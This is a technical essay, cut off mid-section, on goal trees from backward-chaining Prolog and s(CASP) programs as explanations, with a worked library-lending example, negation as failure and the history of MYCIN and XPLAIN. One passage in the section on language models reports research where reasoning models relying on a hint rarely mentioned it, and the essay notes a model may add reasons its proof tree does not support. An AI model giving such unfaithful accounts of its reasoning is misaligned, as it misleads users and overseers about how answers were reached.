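# Goal trees from backward-chaining logic programs as explanations of language model answers

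## Backward chaining, goal trees and what is asked of them

In logic programming, a person writes down facts and rules about a subject, and a general-purpose program called the engine works out what follows from them. The facts and rules together form the knowledge base. The best-known logic programming language is Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel designed in Marseille in the summer of 1972. Roussel's wife Jacqueline came up with the name, short for *programmation en logique*, according to *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (1988), the logician Robert Kowalski's memoir of his work with the Marseille group.

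A Prolog engine answers a question by backward chaining. It starts from the statement it has to prove, the goal, looks for a rule whose conclusion matches that statement, and takes the rule's conditions as new goals (subgoals). It stops when only known facts remain. The record of a successful proof is called the goal tree, with the question at the root, subgoals below it and facts at the leaves. In recent years several developers have connected such engines to large language models and offered the goal tree to the user as an explanation of the answer. How much the tree explains depends on how it is produced, and a five-line Prolog program can show most of the reasons why.

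### A small library program

```
may_borrow(P) :- member(P), \+ suspended(P).
suspended(P)  :- overdue(P, Days), Days > 30.
member(ana).
member(ben).
overdue(ben, 45).
```

The first two lines are rules and the last three are facts. The facts are that Ana and Ben are members of a lending library and that Ben has a book 45 days overdue. The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so under the second rule a person is suspended if they have a book overdue by some number of days and that number is greater than 30. Lower-case names inside the brackets, such as `ana`, are constants, which stand for particular things. Names that start with a capital letter, such as `P` and `Days`, are variables, and a rule holds for any values of its variables.

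The sign `\+` means something weaker than "not". *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), which tests whether language models can do the engine's job themselves, tells the models in its prompt that a condition with this sign is satisfied "when it fails to be proven".

Leaving `\+` aside, every line has the form "A if B₁ and … and Bₙ", with exactly one conclusion (the head) and any number of conditions (the body). A fact is the case with no conditions. Logicians call such a sentence a definite clause. In their notation it reads A ∨ ¬B₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Bₙ, and a Horn clause is any disjunction like this with at most one un-negated member. The restriction has a price: "every member is a student or a teacher" is not a Horn clause, because it has two un-negated members. In return, any set of definite clauses has one smallest collection of basic statements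 that makes all of them true, and a basic statement follows from the clauses exactly when it belongs to that collection. The engine never has to reason by cases, and can simply take one goal at a time. (The `may_borrow` rule, with its `\+`, strictly speaking falls outside the Horn class.)

According to Kowalski, logic programming is special because the same sentence can be read in two ways. Read declaratively, the first rule is a library policy that a librarian could agree or disagree with. It can also be read procedurally, as an instruction to show that P may borrow by showing that P is a member and then dealing with the suspension. Much of a goal tree's appeal as an explanation is that it inherits both readings. It records what a computer did, using sentences that somebody could check as claims about the library.

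### How the engine finds a proof

To use a rule, the engine has to determine whether the rule's head matches the goal and, if so, what the variables must stand for. This is called unification. *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (Rocktäschel, 2017) presents it as a short recursive function that compares the two expressions symbol by symbol. If one symbol is a variable, the function records that it stands for the other symbol. If both are the same constant, the function moves on. The match fails if the constants differ or the expressions have different numbers of arguments. For example, `overdue(P, Days)` unifies with `overdue(ben, 45)`, giving P = ben and Days = 45, but `overdue(ana, Days)` does not, because `ana` and `ben` are different constants. The list of what the variables stand for is called a substitution, usually written θ.

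One step of the proof then goes as follows. The engine holds a list of goals G₁, …, Gₙ. It takes G₁, finds a clause "H if B₁ and … and Bₘ" whose head H unifies with G₁ under a substitution θ, and replaces the list with

(B₁, …, Bₘ, G₂, …, Gₙ)θ

that is, the rule's conditions followed by the remaining goals, with θ applied to all of them. A fact has no conditions, so using one just removes a goal. When the list is empty the engine has its proof. The name for this procedure is SLD resolution. In its general form it leaves open which goal to work on and which clause to try; Prolog always takes the leftmost goal and tries the clauses in the order in which they stand in the program. If it gets stuck it backtracks: it returns to the latest goal that still has an untried clause, undoes the substitutions it has made since, and carries on from there. This is depth-first search.

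The engine also gives the variables fresh names each time it uses a clause. A test program from *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* shows why. One rule makes `p(X,Y)` depend on `q(Y,X)` and `s(X)`, and the next makes `q(X,Y)` depend on `r(X)` and `t(Y)`. For the query `p(o1,o2)`, X stands for `o1` in the first rule and for `o2` in the second. Anyone who reads a raw trace and assumes the two X's are the same will misread the second step.

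Here is the query `may_borrow(ana)` in full.

| Goals left | What the engine does |
|---|---|
| `may_borrow(ana)` | Unifies the goal with the head of the first rule, P = ana |
| `member(ana)`, `\+ suspended(ana)` | Finds the fact `member(ana)` and drops that goal |
| `\+ suspended(ana)` | Starts a separate search for a proof of `suspended(ana)` |
| (separate search) `suspended(ana)` | Uses the second rule, P = ana |
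| (separate search) `overdue(ana, Days)`, `Days > 30` | Tries `overdue(ben, 45)`, which does not unify; no other clause is left, so the separate search fails |
| none | Counts `\+ suspended(ana)` as proved and answers yes |

And this is the goal tree:

```
may_borrow(ana)              first rule, P = ana
├── member(ana)              fact
└── \+ suspended(ana)        no proof of suspended(ana) exists
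```

The query `may_borrow(ben)` starts the same way. The engine finds `member(ben)` and opens a separate search for `suspended(ben)`. This time `overdue(ben, Days)` unifies with the fact on file, which sets `Days` to 45. Because 45 is greater than 30, the engine proves that Ben is suspended, so the condition `\+ suspended(ben)` fails. The engine has no other way to prove that Ben is a member and no other rule about borrowing, so the query fails and Prolog returns no.

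Ben is the person likely to want an explanation, but he gets no goal tree, because a goal tree records a successful proof and the query failed. The useful record is the proof of `suspended(ben)`, which the engine built while trying to answer the query. Some engines return it by default. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, s(CASP), a goal-directed relative of Prolog. When a query fails, s(CASP) justifies the "no" with a proof of the query's negation.

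### The goal tree and the search tree

The goal tree leaves out most of the work. What the engine actually went through is the search tree, which also contains the clauses that it tried without success. For Ana it looks like this:

```
may_borrow(ana)                      succeeded
├── member(ana)                      succeeded
└── \+ suspended(ana)                succeeded because the search below failed
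    └── suspended(ana)               failed
        └── overdue(ana, Days)       failed: the only record is overdue(ben, 45)
```

With five clauses the difference is two lines, but it grows quickly. Rocktäschel uses a knowledge base of five facts and two rules about a family and asks whether Abe is Bart's grandfather. The engine has to compare this goal with every clause, including a recorded fact that Abe is Maggie's grandfather, which doesn't match because it names Maggie instead of Bart. The rule that works requires the engine to find a child of Abe's (Homer) and then check whether Homer is a parent of Bart. During that check, the engine tries the fact about Lisa before the one about Bart. The goal tree has a root and two leaves. Most branches of the search tree end at once because unification fails, so they take the engine little time, but a reader would need a long time to go through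 them.

For ordinary goals, omitting failed searches from the goal tree is harmless, because dead ends don't affect whether a proof is valid. A reader can check the three nodes of Abe's tree without knowing about Maggie. But the leaf with `\+` is supported only by a failed search, which the goal tree leaves out. To see why the engine concludes that Ana is in good standing, a reader needs the bottom two lines of the search tree.

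### "Not proved" and "false"

The library program doesn't state that Ana is not suspended. The engine searched for a proof that she is suspended, found none after trying every applicable clause, and continued as if it had proved that she isn't. This rule is called negation as failure, and Clark (1978) gave it its standard formulation in *Negation as Failure*, which says that one may infer not-P "if every possible proof of P fails".

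This is invalid in ordinary logic, as Brass (2017) also shows in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases* with the example of a library. The catalogue lists a book by Lloyd, and the loan records list only a different book. It does not follow that nobody has borrowed Lloyd's book, or that it is available, but Prolog will answer that it is available.

Clark's contribution was to work out what one would have to assume for the inference to be valid. The idea is to read each "if" as "if and only if", so that the clauses on file become complete definitions. For the library program this gives, among others:

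- X has a book overdue by D days if and only if X = ben and D = 45.
- X is suspended if and only if, for some D, X has a book overdue by D days and D > 30.

If we add that Ana and Ben are different people, "Ana is not suspended" follows by ordinary reasoning. Clark showed that every negative conclusion reached by negation as failure follows from this completed version of the knowledge base. So Ana's tree does represent a proof, but its premises are stronger than the five written lines.

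The extra premise, that whatever the knowledge base does not make true is false, is called the closed-world assumption. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, it is merely unknown. People make the closed-world assumption when they read a railway timetable and conclude that a train that isn't listed doesn't run. The assumption is sensible if someone has made sure the list is complete. Prolog treats the loan desk's own database, which may well be complete, the same way as a list of loans compiled from old emails, which probably isn't.

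Suppose Ana has a book 60 days overdue but the desk never recorded it. The engine goes through the same steps as before, produces the same tree and lets her borrow. A reader could check every step against the program and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is a missing fact. If someone now adds `overdue(ana, 60)`, the answer changes to no. This can't happen in a pure Horn program, where new facts can only add conclusions. With `\+`, a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion, so a tree with a `\+` leaf holds only for the records as they were when the engine ran.

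One practical problem is that the search may never end. If the trivially true rule `suspended(P) :- suspended(P).` is placed above the real one, the engine will keep trying to prove the same goal forever. The closed-world assumption still implies that Ana is not suspended, but negation as failure cannot establish this, because the search has to finish before it can fail. Kowalski admits that he found it hard at first to accept a search strategy with this kind of gap, and came round to Prolog only in about 1976.

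The other trap is that a negated condition can give the wrong answer if it is checked before its variables have values. The program above correctly answers the query `may_borrow(X)`, meaning "who may borrow?", with X = ana. Swapping the two conditions in the first rule, so that `\+ suspended(P)` comes before `member(P)`, should make no difference, because the order of an "and" doesn't matter in logic. But the engine now reaches the suspension check before P has a value, and the check fails because somebody (Ben) is suspended. The answer to "who may borrow?" becomes "nobody", while `may_borrow(ana)` still gets a yes. The theory avoids this by allowing a negated goal only once its variables have values, but standard Prolog leaves it to the programmer to ensure this.

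One can also write the policy so that missing information does not count in the borrower's favour. Tudor and colleagues stress the difference between failing to conclude p and concluding that p is false, and s(CASP) has a separate sign for the latter, which needs its own evidence. A library that used it would lend to Ana only if a record showed that her account was clear. It would also turn away everyone whose account nobody had checked, which is presumably why the looser rule is so common.

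### From expert systems to language models

People began using such records as explanations at about the time Prolog appeared, but outside Prolog. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on severe bacterial infections. It reasoned backwards from goals through several hundred rules. Most rules had a number for how strongly their conditions supported their conclusion, so MYCIN's chains of reasoning were weighted arguments and not quite proofs. The program kept what Scott, Clancey and colleagues call a history tree of its goals in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, and physicians could question it about its reasoning with a few simple commands.

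*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group's look back at this work, traces its explanations to a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that in English the same rule would partly justify the program's question to a physician. They took a more demanding standard from a 1973 essay by Anthony Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT. Gorry wanted a program to identify the steps of a deduction and the facts behind them so that an expert "can correct one or more of them if necessary". The group later surveyed 200 physicians, for whom good explanations were the most important requirement for a consultation program. The group also found a limit that any tree of this kind shares. MYCIN could show which rule it had used, but it held no knowledge of why the rule was true. Likewise, nothing in the library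 program would tell Ben why the limit is 30 days.

Language models have created a new use for goal trees. A model can explain its own answer, but, as *Moxia* (2026) points out about mathematical problems, the same generative process produces both the explanation and the answer, so a plausible explanation is not evidence that the model took those steps. Experiments support this concern. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. A logic engine's record does not have this problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) calls a symbolic trace "faithful by construction" and a language model's rationale a reconstruction after the fact. That is fair for the engine, but the trace describes only the engine's process. When a language model writes the text that the user reads,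 the model's process has to be accounted for too.

Usually, the model translates a question into a formal program and a solver does the inference. *DeonticBench* (2026) traces this approach from systems such as Logic-LM and Faithful Chain-of-Thought, both from 2023, to recent work in which models write Prolog for arithmetic and for questions of statute law. *Euclid-MCP* (2026) also reports renewed interest in Prolog and lists human-readable explanations from derivation logs among the reasons. The system in *NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) is a good current example. It retrieves passages relevant to a question, has a language model turn each one into a small Prolog module, and runs a query over the modules. The user gets an answer and a trace that links each step to its source passage.

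### What "trustworthy" can mean

Tudor and colleagues list explanation first among their requirements for trustworthy AI, and say that a goal-directed proof both explains and justifies a decision. Such claims are common in the field, and "trustworthy" has at least three different meanings in them.

Adding Prolog can make a language model's answers more accurate. On ShARC, a set of questions about rules whose answers may depend on the asker's circumstances, Gann and Gertz's system reached 61.1% accuracy, against 42.8% for the same model with retrieved text and no Prolog. That is a large gain, but it doesn't depend on anyone reading the traces. The system still got almost four in ten answers wrong, and a Prolog query produces a trace whether its answer is right or wrong.

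It can also mean that readers are better at telling which answers to rely on. Gorry wanted this, since an expert has to spot a faulty step before correcting it. If R means "the answer is right" and A means "the reader accepts it", then accuracy is P(R), and the reader's discernment is P(A | R) − P(A | not R). Discernment can only be measured by giving people both right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept.

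Finally, it can mean that readers feel more trust, that is, a higher P(A) or a higher score on a questionnaire. The MYCIN group also had this aim, and listed "acceptance" and "persuasion" among its reasons for wanting explanations. The group expected that physicians who had followed the program's reasoning on a few test cases, and found it sensible, would be more likely to trust it on new ones.

Acceptance can rise while discernment falls sharply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Without trees, a reader accepts 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. With trees, the reader is impressed and accepts 76 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 80% in both cases. Acceptance has risen from 65 answers to 94, which would look like a success on a questionnaire. But discernment has dropped from 50 percentage points to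 5, and the share of accepted answers that are right has fallen from 92% to 81%.

Seeing the tree can also lower a reader's trust in an answer. Suppose a librarian sees that Ana's tree depends on the absence of an overdue record, and remembers that the desk was short of staff last week. The librarian will then trust the answer less and check the shelf.

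## Recording a proof and choosing what the tree shows

Prolog answers a query such as `may_borrow(ana)` with yes but keeps no record of the proof, so a developer who wants a goal tree has to collect the steps while the proof is running. The usual tool is a meta-interpreter, which Metalevel's *A Couple of Meta-interpreters in Prolog* defines as an interpreter for a language similar or identical to the one it is written in. Here it is a short Prolog program that runs other Prolog programs. It can be short because Prolog treats rules as data. The built-in operation `clause(Head, Body)` finds a rule whose head unifies with a given goal and returns the rule's conditions, or `true` for a fact.

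### A meta-interpreter for the library program

*Guide to Prolog Programming* has a three-clause meta-interpreter that returns the proof along with the answer. It is enough for pure Horn programs. The library program also contains a `\+` and a `>`, which take two more clauses:

```
prove(true, true) :- !.
prove((A, B), (TreeA, TreeB)) :- !,
    prove(A, TreeA),
    prove(B, TreeB).
prove(\+ G, no_proof(G)) :- !,
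    \+ prove(G, _).
prove(G, computed(G)) :-
    predicate_property(G, built_in), !,
    call(G).
prove(G, node(G, Tree)) :-
    clause(G, Body),
    prove(Body, Tree).
```

The first argument is the goal, and the second is the proof term, a nested expression that holds the tree. Once Prolog reaches the cut, written `!`, it does not try the later clauses.

For the query `prove(may_borrow(ana), T)`, the first four clauses don't apply. The last one looks up the borrowing rule and gets the body `member(ana), \+ suspended(ana)`, which the second clause splits in two. Since `member(ana)` is a fact, its part of the term is `node(member(ana), true)`. For `\+ suspended(ana)`, the third clause starts the separate search for a proof of `suspended(ana)`, which fails. The result is Ana's goal tree, written as a term:

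```
T = node(may_borrow(ana),
         ( node(member(ana), true),
           no_proof(suspended(ana)) ))
```

Ben's query fails and returns no term, but one can ask for the proof of his suspension with `prove(suspended(ben), T)`:

```
T = node(suspended(ben),
         ( node(overdue(ben, 45), true),
           computed(45 > 30) ))
```

The `computed` leaf comes from the fourth clause, which guards against built-in operations. Prolog does the comparison in internal code, so `clause` has nothing to return for `>`. The small interpreter in SICStus Prolog's *Prolog in Prolog* has the same guard. The interpreter in Leanpub's *Reasoning and Inference* has special cases for `\+` and for "does not unify" but none for `>`. On the library program, it would build Ana's tree but stop with a permission error on `suspended(ben)`, the proof needed for Ben's case. Tests that covered only successful loans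 would not reveal this error.

The guard also has to come after the clause for conjunctions. The comma is a built-in in SWI-Prolog, and SWI-Prolog's *Meta interpreter* points out that its definition just calls the same conjunction again. If the guard came first, Prolog would run both of Ana's conditions in a single call, and the tree would have one opaque leaf. The same thing happens to a condition written with `;`, Prolog's "or", unless the developer splits it into two rules. Some systems also prevent `clause` from reading a program's clauses. In GNU Prolog, declaring the facts and rules `dynamic` keeps them accessible.

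A meta-interpreter can give a different result from ordinary Prolog. Suppose someone misspells the negated condition as `\+ suspnded(P)`. Ordinary Prolog stops and reports an unknown procedure. But `clause` finds nothing, so `prove` counts the negation as proved, concludes that Ben can borrow, and produces a tree for that conclusion. The developer should check at loading time that every condition refers to a defined predicate. It is also safer to take both the answer and the tree from the same run of `prove` than to take the answer from Prolog and the tree from the meta-interpreter.

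### What to keep and what to display

The term that `prove` returns contains only the successful proof. MYCIN's history tree also listed, under each goal, the rules the program had tried, whether each had succeeded, and which condition had stopped each one that failed. In an example from Scott and colleagues, the goal is to identify an organism, and the tree shows that rule 9 failed at its first condition and rule 3 succeeded. Physicians didn't have to read the tree themselves because the program consulted it to answer their questions. It still seems best to store the whole search and display only the proof, since nobody can predict which failed branch a reader will ask about.

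A system can save storage by recording nothing and running the proof again on request. Amzi's *Explanation*, a chapter on building expert systems in Prolog, does this in one of its two example systems and stores the supporting rules in the other. Running the proof again is safe only while the facts stay the same. If the desk records Ana's overdue book after she has borrowed, the second run fails, and the library can no longer explain why it let her borrow.

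The next choice is between one proof and all of them. Suppose the library also suspends people for unpaid fines, and Ben has one:

```
suspended(P) :- unpaid_fine(P).
unpaid_fine(ben).
```

Now `suspended(ben)` has two proofs. Because this rule comes after the old one, `prove` returns the proof based on the overdue book first, and the one based on the fine only if asked for another solution. If Ben sees only the first proof, he may return the book and be refused again because of the fine. One proof is enough to support a yes, but a person who has to act on a refusal needs every proof of the obstacle. In Prolog, `findall(T, prove(suspended(ben), T), Trees)` collects them.

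In systems with weighted rules, an explanation that leaves out any contributing rule misrepresents the result. When a physician asked MYCIN how it had concluded that an organism was *E. coli*, it listed three rules and the physician's own earlier answer, which together had raised the certainty from 0.3 to 0.74.

The number of complete trees grows quickly, though. A conclusion with ten conditions, each provable in two ways, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete trees. Listing the alternative proofs under each condition takes only twenty subtrees and leaves nothing out.

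Negated conditions are harder to display because the term `no_proof(suspended(ana))` contains no reason. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno and Schulz, 2018) surveys explanation methods for a family of logic programs with negation, some of which take negated conditions as assumptions while others explain them further. A leaf with no explanation can be acceptable if its label is accurate, such as "no overdue record for Ana" with the date of the search, rather than "Ana has nothing overdue". The tree can also include the failed search, but this may be huge in a large knowledge base. A workable compromise is to list each rule that could have proved the condition and where it failed.

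Long trees also need cutting. Amzi considers three displays: the numbers of the rules that directly support a conclusion, the text of those rules, or the full tree. A fixed depth limit is the easiest to program, but it can hide important steps. Suppose a new rule lets anyone who may borrow also reserve books. A tree cut after one level reads "Ana may reserve because Ana may borrow" and leaves out the weakest part of the argument, which is the absence of an overdue record. Collapsing the intermediate steps and keeping the leaves would avoid that.

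Limiting what the tree displays doesn't affect the answer, but limiting the search can make the answer wrong. If the engine gives up at some depth inside a `\+` and the interpreter treats that as failure, it will count the negation as proved when the result should be "unknown". For circular rules such as `suspended(P) :- suspended(P).`, a better remedy is to keep a list of the goals above the current one and fail if a goal repeats, as another interpreter in Leanpub's chapter does. The comparison has to be exact. Leanpub's version compares by unification, so it can mistake a goal with an unset variable for a repeat of a more specific goal and miss valid proofs.

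### Templates or a language model

Somebody has to turn the nodes into sentences. MYCIN's rules used a vocabulary of about 60 basic functions, each with a fill-in-the-blanks English template, so the program could translate any new rule that used them. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, describe a similar scheme for s(CASP). By default it renders a condition as "'member' holds (for ana)", a negated one as "there is no evidence that…", and the sign `:-` as "because". A developer can replace these with better wording:

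```
#pred may_borrow(P)    :: '@(P) may borrow'.
#pred not suspended(P) :: 'no record suspends @(P)'.
```

The same templates also translate the program's rules, with "if" in place of "because", so a librarian can read the rules in the words that will later appear in explanations.

Templates can be wrong too. In one of Arias and colleagues' examples, Bob either stays at home or goes to the opera. The default text is "there is no evidence that 'home' holds", and the hand-written replacement is "Bob does not stay at home". The replacement is more pleasant to read, but it is a stronger claim. A faulty template produces the same error every time, though, so a person who knows the subject can check each template once.

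A language model can write smoother text and adapt it to the reader, but it writes new text every time. Given Ana's tree, a model might write, "Ana may borrow because she is a member and returns her books on time." Nothing in the tree supports the second reason. The model might also drop a condition, or turn "no record" into "not suspended". The explanation would therefore need checking, just as the answer does. It would be simpler to word the nodes with templates and use the model only for an introduction, shown beside the tree.

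### HOW, WHY and "why not?"

At question 15 of one consultation, MYCIN asked the physician whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the physician typed WHY. The program replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category. It listed three conditions of the relevant rule that it had already established and the one that was still open. A second WHY moved up a level, and the program replied that the category would help to determine the organism's identity. HOW moved down instead, to the basis for a conclusion. When the physician asked how the program had established the result of the gram stain, a laboratory test, it replied "You said so" and cited question 11.

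Suppose the library program asked a clerk about overdue books instead of looking in the records. If the clerk types WHY at the question about Ana, the program replies "to find out whether Ana is suspended" and shows the 30-day rule. If the clerk types WHY again, it replies "to find out whether Ana may borrow" and adds that she is a member. Once the program has answered, HOW applied to `may_borrow(ana)` shows the borrowing rule and its two conditions, and HOW applied to `member(ana)` shows the recorded fact.

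HOW is easy to program because it only reads the children of a node in the finished proof term. WHY comes in the middle of a proof, before the term is finished. Amzi's interpreter therefore has an extra argument that holds the chain of goals or rules above the current one, ready to print.

"Why may Ben not borrow?" is harder to answer because it concerns a proof that does not exist. MYCIN answered such questions by finding every rule that could have produced the conclusion and reporting where each had stopped. When a physician asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found one such rule, whose second condition, that the organism is a coccus (round), was already known to be false. The physician could then ask why the organism was not a coccus, and the program would reply that it was definitely a rod.

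For Ben, the method stops at `\+ suspended(ben)`, so a useful answer also shows the proof that he is suspended. For Dev, whose name is not on file, it stops at `member(dev)`, and there is nothing further to show.

Amzi's short Prolog program `whynot` misses some reasons why a goal fails. Suppose Cara has two overdue books, one by 5 days and one by 12, and somebody asks why she is not suspended. The program commits to the first way of satisfying each condition, so it finds the first book, reports that 5 is not greater than 30, and does not mention the second book. A full answer has to cover every rule and every way of filling in its variables, and even then it covers only the rules that somebody wrote.

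Often the person wants to know what would have to change. *User Guided Abductive Proof Generation for Answer Set Programming Queries (Extended Version)* (Mahajan, Wong and Strecker, 2022) finds this by abduction, a search for a smallest set of extra facts that would make the query succeed. For Dev this gives `member(dev)`, as long as the user has forbidden the useless answer `may_borrow(dev)`. The method only adds facts, so it can't help Ben, who needs one removed.

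### How s(CASP) proves a negative

s(CASP) can give Ben a tree without a separate procedure for failed queries. It belongs to answer set programming, in which the solution of a program is a set of statements called an answer set. To test a candidate set M, delete every rule that has a condition "not A" where A is in M, and strike the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. M is an answer set if it is exactly the smallest set that satisfies the reduced program.

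For the original library program, let M contain the three facts, `suspended(ben)` and `may_borrow(ana)`. The reduction deletes the borrowing rule for Ben and simplifies Ana's to "Ana may borrow if Ana is a member". The reduced program implies exactly the atoms in M, so M is an answer set. Other programs can have several answer sets or none.

Most solvers in this field first replace the variables with all their possible values and then compute complete answer sets. s(CASP) works backwards from the query, as Prolog does, and returns only the part of an answer set that the query needs. Its treatment of negation starts from Clark's "if and only if" reading of the rules. For suspension, that reading is

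suspended(P) ↔ ∃D (overdue(P, D) ∧ D > 30).

Negating both sides and moving the negation inwards gives

not suspended(P) ↔ ∀D (not overdue(P, D) ∨ D ≤ 30).

This is the dual rule. There is one for the facts as well: because the only overdue record is Ben's, not overdue(P, D) holds if and only if P ≠ ben or D ≠ 45. The s(CASP) compiler generates the duals automatically, and the engine then proves a negated goal by backward chaining, like any other. Without the auxiliary steps, Ana's tree becomes:

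```
may_borrow(ana)
├── member(ana)                          fact
└── not suspended(ana)
    └── for every D, not overdue(ana, D)
        └── ana ≠ ben                    the only record names ben
```

Ben gets a tree for the negated query:

```
not may_borrow(ben)
├── member(ben)                          fact
└── suspended(ben)
    ├── overdue(ben, 45)                 fact
    └── 45 > 30                          computed
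```

The node `member(ben)` looks odd because membership is no reason to refuse anyone. It comes from the way the compiler writes duals. The borrowing rule can fail because the person is not a member or is suspended, and the compiler restricts the second case to members to avoid finding the same refusal twice. Similarly, in Arias and colleagues' eye clinic example, the tree for why Peter should not have laser surgery lists his short sight next to his lack of money, although the surgery requires short sight. A display meant for the public should leave such nodes out.

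Dual rules also keep the query "who may borrow?" from failing when `not suspended(X)` comes first. Instead, s(CASP) returns the constraint X ≠ ben, and the membership condition then gives X = ana.

Arias and colleagues define the justification tree as the steps of the successful proof of the query, joined to the proof that the program's overall constraints hold. In the opera example, a friend brings her baby on Tuesday and a constraint forbids taking the baby to the opera, so the tree also shows why Tuesday is excluded. They call the tree minimal because it contains only the steps needed to prove the query and check the constraints. It isn't necessarily the shortest possible proof, and it doesn't list all the reasons. Peter's program contains two reasons against laser surgery, but his tree gives only one. To show both, the compiler would have to generate less economical duals, which take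 longer to search. Users can choose from three levels of detail, include or leave out the negated conditions, and open and close branches on a web page.

The paper's largest test is a program that encodes about 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure. For a query about one class of drugs, the tree includes lines such as "there is no evidence that the patient has a history of angioedema", a swelling reaction that makes the drugs dangerous. A doctor may well want to check that line. xclingo, an explanation tool for a conventional solver, omits the line because xclingo doesn't justify negated conditions. It also took 1 minute 53 seconds, because the program has 1,024 answer sets for this query, while s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds. Producing the trees slowed s(CASP) by at most 15%.

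A dual proof still depends on the closed-world assumption. If the desk forgot to record Ana's overdue book, s(CASP) produces the same tree, ending in the same true statement that Ana is not Ben. The tree does show the reader which list has to be complete. Some lines begin with "it is assumed that". For example, Bob goes to the opera if he doesn't stay at home, and stays at home if he doesn't go to the opera, so on most days the rules allow either. The tree for the opera then contains the assumption that he goes to the opera. Such a line is a choice the rules permit, not evidence.

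### Why the rules hold

None of these trees includes a justification for its rules. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, made this objection in a 1983 article after he tried to teach medical students from the program's rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of that article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this reason. The experts had left these steps out because they are the same for every patient, and the program gave good advice without them.

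The reason for a rule matters when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that tetracycline is avoided because it can stain children's teeth can still prescribe it if the infection might kill the child. If the library suspends people after 30 days so that other readers can get the books, a librarian might make an exception for a book that nobody else has requested. Ben's tree shows that 45 is greater than 30 but not why the limit exists, so it doesn't help the librarian decide.

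Clancey also found that some conditions were there to control the program. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, so that MYCIN doesn't ask about a child's drinking. In the trace, the age check looks like a medical finding. The library program has a milder case. The condition `member(P)` comes first in the borrowing rule partly so that P has a value before the engine reaches `\+`, but the tree shows it only as a requirement.

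How much explanation is missing depends on the rule. For definitions and everyday facts, such as "a male patient is not pregnant", Clancey thought it enough to name the kind of rule. Causal rules need more, and there is no natural place to stop because each step can be broken into finer ones. Clancey suggested stopping at something the reader already understands, such as why black teeth are undesirable. Amzi makes a similar distinction. A program that outputs "wait 5 minutes and try again" when a car won't start and smells of petrol has the right rule for a flooded engine but no representation of what a flooded engine is. For a program that identifies a white albatross as a Laysan albatross, the rule is the whole explanation because that is how people classify the birds.

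William Swartout's XPLAIN addressed the problem by keeping the reasons from the start, though it was not a reply to Clancey's article, which came after Swartout's thesis, *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981). Swartout was working on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not much larger than the useful ones. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which it could explain by translating its code into English. Others asked questions like "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?", and the experimenter had to supply the reason, in this case that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

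Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such a program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. In XPLAIN, the developer writes down facts and general methods separately. The domain model holds the facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace. The domain principles hold the methods, such as how to allow for anything that makes a patient more sensitive to a drug. An automatic programmer starts from an abstract goal, applies the principles to the facts and generates the advice program step by step, recording its work. When a doctor asks why the program checks potassium, XPLAIN can use this record to trace the check back to the principle and the fact that produced it.

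This answers Clancey's objection as far as the domain model goes, but somebody has to state the reasons formally before the program exists. Swartout's trials also revealed that XPLAIN did not handle questions about what the program's terms meant. One subject, asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, wondered whether "stable" covered function that was abnormal but not changing.

Clancey later became less confident that a rule has one correct justification. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) prefers the term design rationale, meaning a record of why people adopted a rule and what was wrong with the previous one. On that view, a doctor can learn from XPLAIN's record what the system's makers had in mind, but may still think they were mistaken.

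Current systems that combine Prolog with language models, such as Gann and Gertz's, usually attach a source to each rule instead of a reason. In the library example, the 30-day rule would link to a paragraph of the lending policy. Ben could then see that the limit comes from the library, not a programmer, and check whether the paragraph says 30 days. The source provides most of the justification for a rule that holds because someone with authority adopted it, but much less of the justification for a causal rule. If the tetracycline rule links to a guideline that merely repeats the age limit, the link adds authority but doesn't explain the limit, so it doesn't help a doctor with an unusual patient. If another passage explains the damage to the teeth, the developer should link to that as well.

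A negated leaf, such as "no overdue book is recorded", has no passage to link to, because it holds when the engine finds no matching record. The nearest substitute is a link to the list the engine searched, with the date of its last update and the name of whoever keeps it complete.

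## Connecting the logic program to the language model

A goal tree supports whatever the engine proved. Whether the user reads the same thing depends on how the developer connects the engine to the language model. There are four common arrangements:

```
Gathering context
  user asks → model writes query → engine returns result and tree
            → model writes response

Checking
  user asks → model writes response → model turns it into queries
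            → engine returns verdicts and trees

Translating
  user asks → model writes query, and often the program too
            → engine returns answer and tree

Filling gaps
  user asks → model writes query → engine searches, and calls the model
              for missing rules and facts → engine returns answer and tree
```

Suppose Ana asks a library chatbot whether she can borrow a book, and the chatbot uses the engine to gather context for the model. The model translates her question into `may_borrow(ana)`, and the engine proves it from rules that the library staff wrote. The result goes into the model's prompt along with her question, and the model writes the response. The goal tree supports only the result in the prompt, so if the model writes "Yes, and you can keep it for three weeks", the tree doesn't support the loan period.

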